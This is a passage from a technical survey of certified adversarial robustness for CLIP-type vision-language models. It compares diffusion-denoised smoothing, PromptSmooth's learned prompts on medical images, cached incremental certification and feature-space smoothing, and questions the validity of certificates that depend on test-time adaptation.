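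The other reason is that the attack may have missed something. A search with 100 steps and noisy gradients doesn't try every possible change, so some of the images that survived it may still be vulnerable. The gap contains both kinds of image, and nothing in the experiment tells them apart. (The two figures also use different numbers of votes, 100 for the attack and 10,000 for the certificate. An image that barely keeps its majority would pass with many votes and lead to an abstention with few, so they are not strict limits on the accuracy of one procedure.)

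In *CLIPure*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) defend CLIP by shifting each image's embedding towards that of a neutral text, "a photo of a.", before classifying the image. They reported 72.6% accuracy on ImageNet under a strong standard attack, compared with 59.6% for the best earlier defence. In the current version of the paper, they warn that the evaluation was not a genuine adaptive attack, because the settings hid the defence's gradients from the attacker. The 72.6% is therefore weak evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who knows how it works.

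TeCoA is also no longer the strongest form of adversarial fine-tuning. *Robust CLIP* (2024) introduced FARE, which trains without labels and keeps much more of CLIP's clean accuracy outside ImageNet than TeCoA does. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) uses adversarial training from the start instead of adding it to a finished model, and reports almost seven times FARE's accuracy under attack on Stanford Cars. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026), TeCoA's accuracy under attack averages 2.3% over 15 datasets, while the best of three later methods averages 8.7%.

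These later results are for attacks that change each pixel value by at most a few grey levels, rather than attacks of limited Euclidean length. On a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, changing every value by 4 grey levels gives an $\ell_2$ length of about 6.1, far outside the radii certified here. The results therefore can't be compared with the 44.5%, and it is unclear how much of the wrapper's lead would remain against the newer models.

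### Comparison with an ImageNet diffusion model

ImageNet is the only dataset in these tests for which a specialised diffusion model is available. Choi and colleagues put the denoiser that Carlini and colleagues used in front of the same CLIP model. The table shows certified accuracy in percent.

| Denoiser for CLIP-B/32 | Clean, σ = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | Clean, σ = 0.5 | r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
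| None | 25.0 | 9.8 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| ImageNet diffusion model | 49.8 | 30.2 | 44.2 | 19.8 |
| Text-to-image model, plain | 50.8 | 29.6 | 42.0 | 17.6 |
| Text-to-image model, adapted | 53.4 | 34.2 | 46.0 | 20.6 |

Without adaptation, the general model is about as good as the ImageNet denoiser at the lower noise level and perhaps slightly worse at the higher one. With about 500 images, each figure has a standard error of about two points. The adapted version is ahead by 4 points at radius 0.5 and by 1 point at 1.0, but it also uses a fine-tuned classifier, which the ImageNet denoiser did not have.

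All these figures are far below the 71.1% that Carlini and colleagues certified at radius 0.5 with BEiT-Large. Most of the difference comes from the classifier, since this CLIP model classifies only 58.2% of clean ImageNet images correctly. With an ordinary ResNet-50 in place of CLIP, the adapted wrapper certified 50.4% at radius 0.5 and 34.0% at 1.0. In the same test, a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images did worse at radius 0.5 (48.6%) but better at 1.0 (37.0%).

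### What adaptation adds

On ImageNet, most of the improvement over smoothing without a denoiser comes from putting any good denoiser in front of CLIP. At radius 0.5, the plain wrapper adds 20 points and adaptation adds another 5. At radius 1.0, the gains are 16 and 3 points.

Choi and colleagues also tested adaptation in stages on three of the eight other datasets. The table shows certified accuracy in percent.

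| Adaptation | ImageNet | STL-10 | SUN | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5: none | 29.6 | 55.2 | 28.3 | 43.6 |
| r = 0.5: denoiser only | 31.8 | 66.0 | 30.7 | 43.8 |
| r = 0.5: denoiser and CLIP | 34.2 | 66.0 | 32.1 | 45.7 |
| r = 1.0: none | 17.6 | 27.0 | 17.3 | 21.8 |
| r = 1.0: denoiser only | 19.4 | 40.8 | 19.3 | 27.3 |
| r = 1.0: denoiser and CLIP | 20.6 | 41.2 | 22.5 | 28.9 |

Adaptation helps most on STL-10, where it adds 14 points at radius 1.0. STL-10 images are 96 × 96 pixels, well below the size the denoiser normally works at, which may be why the unadapted version does so poorly there. The other five datasets have no results without adaptation, so we can't tell how much it contributes to the 44.5% average.

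The gain from adapting the denoiser seems to come from the classifier term in its training objective. Without that term ($\lambda = 0$), the denoiser learns only what the generated images look like. It then certified 30.0% of ImageNet at radius 0.5, against 29.6% for the plain wrapper with no fine-tuning, and clean accuracy at $\sigma = 0.5$ fell from 42.0% to 38.0%. With $\lambda = 0.01$, both figures were about 2 points higher than the plain wrapper's. The term requires gradients through CLIP, so someone who can only query a classifier would have to use the plain wrapper or estimate the gradients from queries. Generating four images per class instead of one added about 1 point on ImageNet at either radius and took four times as much computation to generate the images.

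### Crops, satellites and skin

Three specialised datasets are a harder test of the claim of generality: photographs of diseased crops (CropDiseases), satellite images of land use (EuroSAT) and images of skin lesions (ISIC). The results are for attacks of length 0.5 and, in the last column, for a certified radius of 1.0.

| Dataset | Undefended, clean | TeCoA, attack | Wrapped, attack | Certified, r = 0 | Certified, r = 0.5 | Certified, r = 1.0 |
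|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CropDiseases | 20.9 | 2.2 | 11.5 | 16.8 | 4.3 | 0.8 |
| EuroSAT | 42.6 | 0.6 | 29.0 | 39.0 | 11.0 | 5.0 |
| ISIC | 27.3 | 4.2 | 17.6 | 33.7 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

The wrapper is more accurate than TeCoA under attack on all three, but its certificates are weak. CLIP's low accuracy on such images only partly explains this. On the eight general datasets, two thirds of the images that the smoothed classifier gets right are still certified at radius 0.5. On these three, only 17% to 28% are, so even the correct answers have much narrower majorities. The denoiser may have been trained on fewer such images, or CLIP may be closer to confusing their classes to begin with. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

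## Learning text prompts instead of adding a denoiser: PromptSmooth

Diffusion smoothing is hard to apply to medical images. A denoiser trained on everyday photographs has learned little about stained tissue or chest X-rays, and privacy rules often prevent researchers from collecting the many medical images needed to train a new one. *PromptSmooth* (Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) uses no denoiser. It leaves the noisy copies as they are and changes the text prompts of a medical vision-language model so that the model recognises more of them. The prompts can be learned from a few labelled images or from the test image itself. Only learning from the labelled images keeps the smoothing certificate valid, but the best results depend on learning from the test image.

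### What a text prompt can change

In a CLIP-type model, each class prompt becomes a vector $w_i$, which the model compares with the image vector $u$. For tissue images, a hand-written prompt might be "An H&E image patch of {class}", where H&E is the standard stain in pathology. The text encoder receives each word of the prompt as an input vector. Prompt learning keeps the vectors for the class name and replaces all the others with free vectors that training can adjust:

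$$t_i = [\,p_{i1}\;\; p_{i2}\;\; \cdots\;\; p_{iM}\;\; \text{class name}_i\,]$$

The main experiments use $M = 5$. Both encoders stay frozen.

Prompts can only move the class vectors towards the places where noisy images of each class end up. They can't undo the effect of noise on $u$, because the image encoder doesn't take the prompts as input. Moving the class vectors is enough if noise shifts all the images of a class in roughly the same direction. If noise moves images of tumour and healthy tissue to the same place, no choice of prompts can separate them. A denoiser doesn't have this limitation, because it changes the image before the encoder processes it.

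Once the defender has learned the prompts, certifying an image takes no more computation than smoothing the bare model.

### Learning from a few labelled images

The few-shot version needs a small set of labelled images $(x_n, y_n)$ from the task. It adds Gaussian noise to them and adjusts the prompts $P$ to minimise the usual classification loss:

$$\min_P \;\; \mathbb{E}_\delta\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell_{\text{CE}}\big(F_P(x_n+\delta),\, y_n\big)$$

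$F_P$ returns the class probabilities of the model with prompts $P$. This is the noise training of 2019, except that only the prompt vectors are updated, using gradients passed back through the text encoder. Hussein and colleagues train on 16 images per class for 50 passes, so a task with nine classes requires 144 labelled images. They draw the noise from a range of levels so that one set of prompts works for every $\sigma$. In their tests, more labelled images gave higher certified accuracy, and 8 learned vectors per prompt worked best.

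### Learning from the test image

The zero-shot version has no labels. When a test image $x$ arrives, it makes 100 noisy copies, averages the model's class probabilities over them, and takes one gradient step on the prompts to lower the entropy of that average:

$$\min_P \;\; H\Big(\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[F_P(x+\delta)\big]\Big), \qquad H(q) = -\sum_i q_i \log q_i$$

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. With two classes, it is 0.69 for an even split, 0.33 for 90% against 10%, and zero when one class has all the probability. Averaging the copies' probabilities before computing entropy is different from averaging their entropies. If the model assigns all the probability to "tumour" for half of the copies and to "normal" for the other half, each copy has zero entropy, but the average is an even split, which has the highest possible entropy. Lowering the entropy of the average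 therefore favours predictions that are both confident and consistent across copies. In effect, the step strengthens whichever class is already ahead.

The wording of the starting prompt also seems to matter. In one test, changing it from "An H&E image patch of" to "An H&E noisy image patch of" raised certified accuracy at radius 0.25 from 32% to 38%.

The full *PromptSmooth* system combines the two. It starts from the few-shot prompts and then takes the entropy step for each test image.

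### Results on tissue images

The main comparison uses PLIP, a CLIP-type model trained on histopathology images (microscope images of tissue), and KatherColon, a data set of colon tissue images in nine classes. Certification uses 10,000 noisy copies per image with $\alpha = 0.001$. The table shows certified accuracy in percent at each radius, using the best of four noise levels (0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0) for that radius.

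| Method | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLIP with hand-written prompts | 38.2 | 20.8 | 17.6 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Prompts learned on clean images | 56.0 | 16.4 | 14.2 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Denoised smoothing | 39.2 | 31.0 | 25.6 | 17.4 | 14.6 |
| Diffusion smoothing | 49.0 | 41.0 | 34.0 | 26.0 | 16.0 |
| PromptSmooth, zero-shot | 49.0 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 28.6 | 27.4 |
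| PromptSmooth, few-shot | 67.6 | 52.2 | 35.6 | 26.4 | 17.6 |
| PromptSmooth, both parts | 81.0 | 74.8 | 73.2 | 48.4 | 45.6 |

Hussein and colleagues emphasise the last row, which is ahead of diffusion smoothing at every radius, and by 29.6 points at radius 1.5. The few-shot prompts alone lead diffusion smoothing by 19 points at radius 0.25 and by 11 at 0.5, but from 0.75 onwards they are roughly level with it, never more than 2 points ahead.

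Nearly all of the advantage at large radii therefore comes from the entropy step, which, oddly, hardly changes clean accuracy. At the noise level used for radii 0.5 and 0.75, adding this step to few-shot prompts raises clean accuracy from 75.6% to 76.6% and certified accuracy at radius 0.75 from 35.6% to 73.2%.

Those two columns probably use a noise level of 0.25, since the clean accuracies change just where lower and higher levels would take over. Certifying a radius of 0.75 at $\sigma = 0.25$ allows at most three of 10,000 votes to go to other classes. About half of the correctly classified images meet this requirement with few-shot prompts, and 96% do with the entropy step.

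### Labels, data and sample size

The few-shot prompts are learned from 144 labelled images of the same tissue types as the test images, while neither denoiser gives the classifier any labels. At small radii, labels alone can outweigh a good denoiser. The prompts in the second row of the table come from CoOp, an existing method that learns prompts only from clean images, and they certify 56.0% of images at radius 0.25, compared with 49.0% for diffusion smoothing. Training on noise clearly helps too, since at radius 0.5 the prompts learned on clean images certify only 16.4%, while those learned on noisy images certify 52.2%.

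PLIP's accuracy also limits the denoisers. With hand-written prompts, it classifies 56.6% of the lightly noised images correctly, and adding a denoiser can't be expected to improve much on that. Diffusion smoothing keeps 53.0% clean accuracy at the noise level it uses from radius 0.25 upwards, so it preserves most of PLIP's accuracy. At the noise level used for radii of 1.0 and above, the few-shot prompts reach 50.4% clean accuracy, slightly below diffusion smoothing even though they use labels.

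The obvious next experiment is to put a diffusion model in front of PLIP and use prompts learned from labelled images, ideally denoised ones. The theory allows this, since fixed prompts and a fixed denoiser form one base classifier. The combination might well beat either method alone at middle radii, but the published comparison does not include it.

A reviewer of the paper said the implementation of the two denoising baselines was unclear and questioned whether the comparison was fair. Hussein and colleagues replied that they had used the same medical model for both baselines and their own method. The denoiser's training data matters at least as much as the classifier, but the paper identifies neither the diffusion model nor the data it was trained on. It describes diffusion smoothing in general as using off-the-shelf models trained on large image collections, and it lists the need for extensive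 medical data as a drawback. If the test used a public model trained on ordinary photographs, which seems likely, the results show how a mismatched denoiser performs on tissue images. A diffusion model trained on histopathology could do considerably better.

The number of test images is also in doubt. The paper gives it as 500, so every score should be a multiple of 0.2%, and most are. But every score for diffusion smoothing, on all three data sets in the main text, is a whole percentage. This would be extremely unlikely with 500 images, whereas 100 images would always produce whole percentages. With 100 images, the standard error on the 41.0% is about 5 points, and the few-shot lead of 11 points at radius 0.5 is roughly two standard errors.

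### Chest X-rays and scores at chance level

The other comparison with both denoisers uses MedCLIP, a vision-language model for X-rays, on two sets of chest images, COVID (two classes) and RSNA Pneumonia (three classes). The table shows certified accuracy in percent. The last row of each block shows what a classifier would score by returning the same class for every image, assuming the classes are equally common.

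| Data set and method | r = 0.1 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID, denoised smoothing | 54.6 | 48.4 | 45.8 | 36.0 |
| COVID, diffusion smoothing | 37.0 | 22.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| COVID, zero-shot | 62.0 | 60.6 | 50.0 | 49.8 |
| COVID, few-shot | 58.0 | 48.8 | 47.6 | 42.8 |
| COVID, both parts | 69.0 | 68.4 | 52.8 | 52.6 |
| COVID, constant answer | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
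| RSNA, denoised smoothing | 27.6 | 21.0 | 9.4 | 1.8 |
| RSNA, diffusion smoothing | 40.0 | 28.0 | 12.0 | 1.0 |
| RSNA, zero-shot | 35.4 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 33.2 |
| RSNA, few-shot | 34.4 | 31.2 | 27.0 | 23.6 |
| RSNA, both parts | 40.8 | 35.8 | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| RSNA, constant answer | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

A classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust, because no attack can change its answer. That label receives every vote, so certified accuracy equals the share of images that belong to that class and stays flat up to the largest radius the procedure can certify. The zero-shot scores on RSNA show the same pattern.

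These figures probably come from a constant answer, but the paper does not report the class balance of the test sample, which is needed to confirm it. Splitting 500 images as evenly as possible among three classes gives 167, 167 and 166 images, or 33.4%, 33.4% and 33.2%. The zero-shot system's clean accuracy at the higher noise level is 33.4%, and its certified accuracies are 33.4% and 33.2%.

The same pattern appears on other datasets. On KatherColon, which has nine classes, unadapted PLIP's accuracy levels off under heavy noise at 11.0%, or 55 of 500 images, which is about one ninth. On PanNuke, which has two tissue classes, it levels off at 50.0%. On SkinCancer, which has sixteen classes, accuracy with prompts learned on clean images levels off at 6.2%, or 31 of 500 images. These results are consistent with balanced samples and a model that predicts the same class for every image once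 the noise is heavy enough.

On both X-ray sets, no method with a valid certificate beats always predicting the same class at radius 0.25 or above. Diffusion smoothing does especially badly on COVID, where its clean accuracy is only 44% at the noise level used for those radii. This is below chance, which is possible because abstentions count as errors, and poor accuracy would be expected from a denoiser that was not trained on X-rays. At radii 0.5 and 0.75, the few-shot prompts beat denoised smoothing by 2 and 7 points on COVID and by 18 and 22 points on RSNA, but these leads have little practical meaning because the accuracies are below chance. The KatherColon results are much better evidence that learning prompts from noisy images works.

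### Which certificates hold

The smoothing theorem compares a base classifier's votes at the clean image with its votes at the attacked one, so the classifier must be the same for both. The few-shot prompts meet this condition because the defender learns them once, before any test image arrives, so their certified radii are as sound as those obtained with a denoiser.

The entropy step learns new prompts from whatever image arrives. Write $P(x)$ for the prompts that it learns from image $x$, and $g_P$ for the smoothed classifier with prompts $P$. Counting votes on the clean image certifies that

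$$g_{P(x)}(x+a) = g_{P(x)}(x) \qquad \text{whenever } \lVert a\rVert_2 < R$$

But when a deployed system receives the attacked image $x+a$, it learns its prompts from that image and returns $g_{P(x+a)}(x+a)$. The certificate covers classifying the attacked image with prompts learned from the clean image, which never happens in use.

The gap is easier to see in an exaggerated version of the method that classifies the image it receives without adding noise, then counts every noisy copy as a vote for that label. The votes are unanimous, so at $\sigma = 0.5$ the formula gives every image a radius of 1.60, but the system is exactly as easy to attack as the undefended classifier.

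The entropy step has a milder form of the same problem. It uses 100 noisy copies of the image together, and averaging 100 copies with a noise level of 0.5 reduces the noise to 0.05. The prompts can therefore depend on a nearly clean view of the image, but the radius formula holds only for a classifier that uses one noisy copy at a time.

Near a decision boundary, two certificates can contradict each other. Suppose that at $\sigma = 0.5$ the average prediction for an image is 51% "tumour" and 49% "normal". In the worst case, an attack of length 0.025 is enough to reverse those figures. The entropy step then strengthens "tumour" for the clean image and "normal" for the attacked one. If several such steps raised each image's leading label to 99.9% of the votes, the two images would get different labels, each with a certified radius of about 1.5, although they lie 0.025 apart. A single gradient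 step will usually fall well short of that, but Hussein and colleagues found that certified accuracy rose with every increase in the number of steps, up to 8, as it should if each step makes the votes more unanimous.

This objection follows from the conditions of the theorem, and it means that the radii of the zero-shot and combined systems are unproven. The paper reports no attacks, so it gives no empirical evidence of whether attacks inside those radii would succeed. A meaningful test would have to attack the entropy step along with the classifier, because an attacker who knows the defence can choose a perturbation that steers the prompts.

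None of the paper's three reviewers raised the problem. When two of them asked about types of attack and the focus on Gaussian noise, Hussein and colleagues replied, correctly for the few-shot prompts, that Cohen's theorem protects against every attack within the certified radius.

### Possible replies

Earlier methods that choose a noise level for each image had the same flaw, and Súkeník and colleagues called their certificates "not justified". *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2020), which proposes one such method, notes that the classical certificate no longer applies directly once the noise depends on the input, and adds a memory to the classifier.

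*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) might offer a starting point for defending the practice. It agrees that the clean and perturbed inputs must go through the same smoothed classifier, but argues that smoothing inherently depends on the clean input and favours what it calls a certification-wise approach. Applied to prompts, this would mean learning them from the clean image and keeping them for every perturbed version of it. The certificate would then be valid, but someone would have to hold the clean image and pass its prompts to the deployed system. A system with access to the clean image would not need to classify the attacked one.

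The defender of an ordinary smoothed classifier can compute the radius from whatever image arrives, attacked or not. But with the entropy step, a radius larger than the attack proves only that the clean original would have received the same label under prompts learned from the attacked image. The attacker has influenced those prompts, so the original may get a different label under prompts learned from the original itself.

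*Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2021) proposes "certification through adaptation", which adapts a network during inference without additional training. Any scheme of this kind keeps its certificate if the adaptation depends only on things an attacker can't change, such as the noise level. If the adaptation depends on the image, which an attacker can change, the certificate may no longer hold.

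### Repairing the entropy step

The simplest fix is to adapt the prompts separately for each noisy copy. For a noisy copy $z$, the system learns prompts $P(z)$ from $z$ alone, uses them to classify $z$, and counts the result as one vote. The adaptation is then part of the base classifier, so the usual radius applies.

Much of the benefit would probably disappear, however, if the prompt were adapted to each noisy copy separately. Lowering the entropy of a single prediction mostly makes the model more confident in the label it already prefers, and the vote counts only labels. In the original method, the gain comes from adapting to many copies together, which changes some minority-class predictions to match the others. Adding fresh noise to a single copy, as *DiffSmooth* does after denoising, would produce more copies to adapt to, but they would share all the errors of the first.

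Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, provide a theorem for systems that look at the input several times and let each look depend on the results of earlier ones. If look $i$ adds Gaussian noise at level $\sigma_i$, the certified radius is

$$R = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

This is the standard formula with the overall noise level given by $1/\sigma^2 = \sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2$. Each look at the image uses up part of a fixed noise budget. The proof uses the same privacy theory as the later *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*. Lyu and colleagues use this result against attacks that change every pixel slightly. A first noisy look produces a mask that hides irrelevant parts of the image, so the second look can use less noise. On ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy by up to 1.6 points.

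When the theorem is applied to the entropy step, the 100 shared copies reduce the largest certifiable radius. If those copies and the voting copy all have noise at $\sigma = 0.5$, the overall level is $0.5/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.05, and the radius drops from 1.60 to 0.16. To keep the overall level at 0.5 while using half of the budget to learn prompts, each of the 100 copies would need noise at a level of about 7, seven times the full range of a pixel, and the voting copy would need noise at 0.71. Each of the 10,000 votes would also need its own 100 new copies, because $p_A$ is the probability of the label over the entire process.

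Splitting the budget this way has no advantage over adapting to each copy separately. A suitably weighted average of several noisy views of the same image is one noisy copy at the overall noise level, and it contains all the information in the separate views. A method certified this way therefore cannot achieve any gain from the original entropy step that depends on a clearer view of the image.

A third possibility is to borrow from *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, which certifies its choice of noise level with a separate vote. A defender could prepare a short list of prompt sets, for example one for each type of scanner, and choose among them by a certified vote. The final radius would be the smaller of the radius certified for that choice and the radius certified for the classification. This would allow much less adaptation than an unrestricted gradient step, and nobody seems to have tried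 it on prompts.

### Computing time

Hussein and colleagues report the following times on an A100 graphics card.

| Method | Training | Certification per image | Total for 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoised smoothing | 8 h 47 min | 17 s | 11 h 9 min |
| Diffusion smoothing | none | 4 min 40 s | 38 h 53 min |
| PromptSmooth | 40 s | 1.9 s | 17 min |

The last column follows from the first two. For a single noise level, diffusion smoothing is faster than denoised smoothing only up to about 120 images, because it takes 263 seconds longer per image but avoids the 8 hours and 47 minutes needed to train a denoiser. A defender who wants four noise levels has to train four denoisers, which moves the break-even point to about 480 images if the work is spread evenly over the levels.

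*PromptSmooth* is faster from the first image. It processes each image 9 times faster than denoised smoothing and 147 times faster than diffusion smoothing because it classifies the noisy copies without denoising them first. Using only fixed few-shot prompts should be at least as fast as the full system, since it skips the entropy step.

The repaired entropy step would lose most of this advantage. Each of the 10,000 copies would need its own backward pass through the text encoder and its own new set of class vectors. With nine classes, that means encoding 90,000 prompts per image. If encoding a prompt takes about as long as encoding an image, and a backward pass takes twice as long, certification would take just under a minute. Tuning the prompt on 100 noisier versions of each copy would add a million image encodings and bring the total to about 4 minutes, close to the time for diffusion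 smoothing.

### PromptSmooth++: changing the image encoder as well

Text prompts can't change where a noisy image lands in the embedding space, which hurts accuracy at high noise levels. On KatherColon, the clean accuracy of the few-shot prompts falls from 81.2% at the lowest noise level to 50.4% at the level used for large radii. Shamshad, Hussein and Nandakumar, three of the four people who wrote *PromptSmooth*, name this weakness in *Parameter-Efficient Multimodal Adaptation for Certified Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025), where they write that text-only prompts neglect the visual side and struggle under heavy noise. Their new method, *PromptSmooth++*, also has two variants.

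The few-shot variant learns visual prompts together with the text prompts. Visual prompts are learned vectors fed into the image encoder alongside the image, so they can change how the encoder processes a noisy image without changing its weights. Learning both lets the image vectors and the class vectors move towards each other.

The zero-shot variant adapts the image encoder at test time with LoRA, which adds small trainable corrections to frozen weight matrices and is also used in FT-CADIS. It tunes these corrections with an entropy loss on noisy inputs. Shamshad and colleagues report significantly higher certified accuracy than existing baselines for both variants together, across several medical models and image types, and conclude that adapting the visual side is essential.

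The few-shot variant's certificate is valid for the same reason as before, because its prompts are fixed before any test image arrives. The zero-shot variant faces the same objection as the entropy step if it tunes the corrections on noisy copies of the image it has received and then uses those corrections for all the votes. The gap between certified and actual robustness could even be wider, because text prompts can only change one vector per class, while an attacker who influences corrections inside the image encoder can also change how the model represents the image.

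The same repair applies here but takes more computation. A noisy copy can keep its image vector when its text prompts change, but corrections inside the image encoder change that vector. Each of the 10,000 copies therefore needs a forward and a backward pass to learn its corrections, then a second forward pass to be classified. If a backward pass again counts as two forward passes, that is about four times the computation of ordinary smoothing, not counting any extra noisy versions of each copy.

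## Certificates built on the embedding space of vision-language models

Text prompts don't affect the vectors that CLIP's image encoder produces for noisy images, so one method saves time by storing those vectors and reusing them with other prompts. Two methods from 2026 use the embedding space to certify something different. One bounds how far an attack can rotate the image vector, and the other finds where the label changes as the meaning of an image shifts.

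### Reusing the noisy copies when the prompts change

A certificate for a CLIP classifier covers one set of prompts. Changing the class names, or just the template around them, creates a new base classifier, and ordinary smoothing would have to encode 100,000 noisy copies of each image again. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (Nirala, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) proposes three ways to avoid this, under the name Open Vocabulary Certification. All three start from a full certification run on the same image, so they help only when someone tries many prompts on the same images.

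Modified incremental smoothing adapts an earlier method for recertifying a network after compressing it. It saves the random seeds and the predicted labels from runs with known prompts. For a new prompt, it recreates 10,000 of the noisy copies, classifies them, and finds the known prompt whose labels differ least. If the labels differ on no more than 1% of the copies, it computes an upper confidence bound $\zeta$ on the disagreement and certifies

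$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A - \zeta)$$

where $p_A$ is the lower bound on the top class's vote share under the known prompt. Switching prompts can cost that class at most a share $\zeta$ of the votes. If no known prompt is close enough, the method runs the full procedure. Comparing the prompts' text vectors would not be enough, because even prompts with a cosine similarity above 0.98 often gave very different vote shares for the same image.

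The cached version stores the 100,000 image vectors. A new set of prompts then requires only computing new class vectors and comparing them with the stored image vectors. For the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, the stored vectors take 205 MB for each image at each noise level.

The last version reduces this to 8.4 MB by replacing the stored vectors with a multivariate normal distribution that has the same mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Class scores are linear in the image vector, so they follow $\mathcal{N}(P\mu, P\Sigma P^\top)$, where the rows of $P$ are the class vectors. The method draws 100,000 sets of scores from this distribution and counts how often each class scores highest.

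The table shows how many times faster each version is than ordinary smoothing with 100,000 copies, after the first run.

| CLIP encoder and data set | Incremental, σ = 0.12 | Incremental, σ = 0.25 | Incremental, σ = 1.0 | Cached | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1.68 | 1.32 | 0.94 | 46 | 137 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.02 | about 46 | about 137 |
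| ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 2.18 | 1.74 | 1.02 | about 70 | about 217 |
| ViT-B/32, CIFAR-10 | 3.27 | 2.38 | 1.08 | about 70 | about 217 |

The incremental version saves little at high noise levels because CLIP's predictions become so erratic that few known prompts agree with the new one. With the cache, certifying an ImageNet image with the ResNet-50 takes 1.4 seconds instead of 67, and most of the 1.4 seconds is spent reading from disk. The speedup grows with the size of the encoder, reaching a factor of about 1,000 for the largest one tested, which needs almost ten minutes to encode 100,000 copies.

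### Which of the three are exact

Only the cached version gives the same radius as ordinary smoothing. Nirala and colleagues use scatter plots to show the differences for the other two versions on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but don't give averages. The formulas do show how large the loss in radius can be.

Suppose all 100,000 copies get the same label under a known prompt at $\sigma = 0.25$, which certifies a radius of 0.95. If the new prompt agrees on all 10,000 copies used to compare them, the incremental version certifies 0.79, with an error probability of 0.001 for each bound. If it disagrees on 1% of them, the radius falls to 0.55. These smaller radii are sound in principle, but the method uses the same copies to pick the closest of up to 70 known prompts and to compute $\zeta$, which makes the disagreement look smaller than it is. Dividing the error probabilities by 70 would correct this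 and lower the 0.79 only to about 0.76. The same caution applies to trying many prompts on cached copies and reporting the largest radius.

The normal approximation does not give a valid certificate, because its confidence bound accounts for the random draws from the fitted distribution but not for the difference between that distribution and the real one. Large radii depend on the rare noisy copies that get a different label, where the fit is hardest to check, and the approximate radius sometimes exceeded the correct one at large radii. Nirala and colleagues therefore multiply $p_A$ by 0.99, after which the radius was almost never too large in their tests. The correction caps the radius at 0.58 for $\sigma = 0.25$, compared with 0.95 for ordinary smoothing, but reduces it by only about 0.01 for an image with a 90% vote share.

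### Combining the cache with a denoiser

None of this makes CLIP better at recognising noisy images. Nirala and colleagues say that they improve neither the certificates nor their accuracy, and they suggest image pre-processing as a way to make CLIP more robust. (Their radii also apply to the image after CLIP's own resizing and normalisation.)

A defender can also cache the vectors of denoised copies, as long as the denoiser doesn't depend on the class names. The cache would then save even more time, because denoising takes longer than encoding. The plain text-to-image wrapper of Choi and colleagues would work with a single cache, but their adapted version would need a new one for each list of classes.

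### Feature-Space Smoothing: averaging vectors instead of counting votes

Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, certify the image vector before any class names come in. Write $u(x)$ for the encoder's output, scaled to length 1. The smoothed encoder returns the average vector over noisy copies:

$$\bar{u}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[u(x+\delta)\big], \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

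The certificate depends on how much noise alone turns the vector, which a score between 0 and 1 measures:

$$S(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \mathbb{E}\big[\cos(u(x+\delta),\, u(x))\big]\Big)$$

For every attack $a$, as long as the right side is positive,

$$\cos\big(\bar{u}(x+a),\, u(x)\big) \;\ge\; 2\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(S(x)) - \frac{\lVert a\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right) - 1$$

The proof holds the clean vector $u(x)$ fixed and gives every input $v$ the score $\frac{1}{2}(1+\cos(u(v), u(x)))$. The average score over noisy copies of $x$, written $S$, replaces the vote share $p_A$. The worst-case argument for votes also works for any score between 0 and 1, so an attack $a$ can't lower the average score below $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(S) - \lVert a\rVert_2/\sigma)$. Doubling this bound and subtracting 1 gives a lower bound on the average cosine. An average of unit vectors has a length of at most 1, so if the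 average cosine is positive, rescaling the average vector to length 1 can't lower it.

For example, suppose $\sigma = 0.5$ and the noisy copies have an average cosine of 0.9 with the clean vector, so that $S = 0.95$. An attack of length 0.25 leaves a cosine of at least 0.75, and an attack of length 0.5 leaves at least 0.48. Xia and colleagues call a feature protected if its cosine stays above 0.5, which holds here up to a radius of 0.49.

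### From a bounded vector to a certified label

This bound also gives a label certificate if each class has a fixed unit vector, or prototype, and the classifier picks the class with the nearest prototype. CLIP's class vectors are such prototypes. Let $t_y$ be the prototype nearest to the clean vector $u$, and let $t_k$ be another prototype. Let $a_y$ and $a_k$ be their cosines with $u$, and let $\rho$ be the cosine between $t_y$ and $t_k$.

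The two classes tie on a plane through the origin, at right angles to $t_y - t_k$. The distance from $u$ to that plane is $(a_y - a_k)/\lVert t_y - t_k\rVert$, and $\lVert t_y - t_k\rVert^2 = 2(1-\rho)$. By Pythagoras, the largest cosine between $u$ and any point on the plane is

$$\gamma_k = \sqrt{1 - \frac{(a_y - a_k)^2}{2(1-\rho)}}$$

A vector whose cosine with $u$ is higher than this must lie on the same side as $u$. If $\gamma$ is the largest of these thresholds over all rivals, the label can't change as long as the cosine bound stays above $\gamma$. Solving for the attack length gives

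$$R = \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(S(x)) - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1+\gamma}{2}\right)\right)$$

### Certifying features and certifying labels

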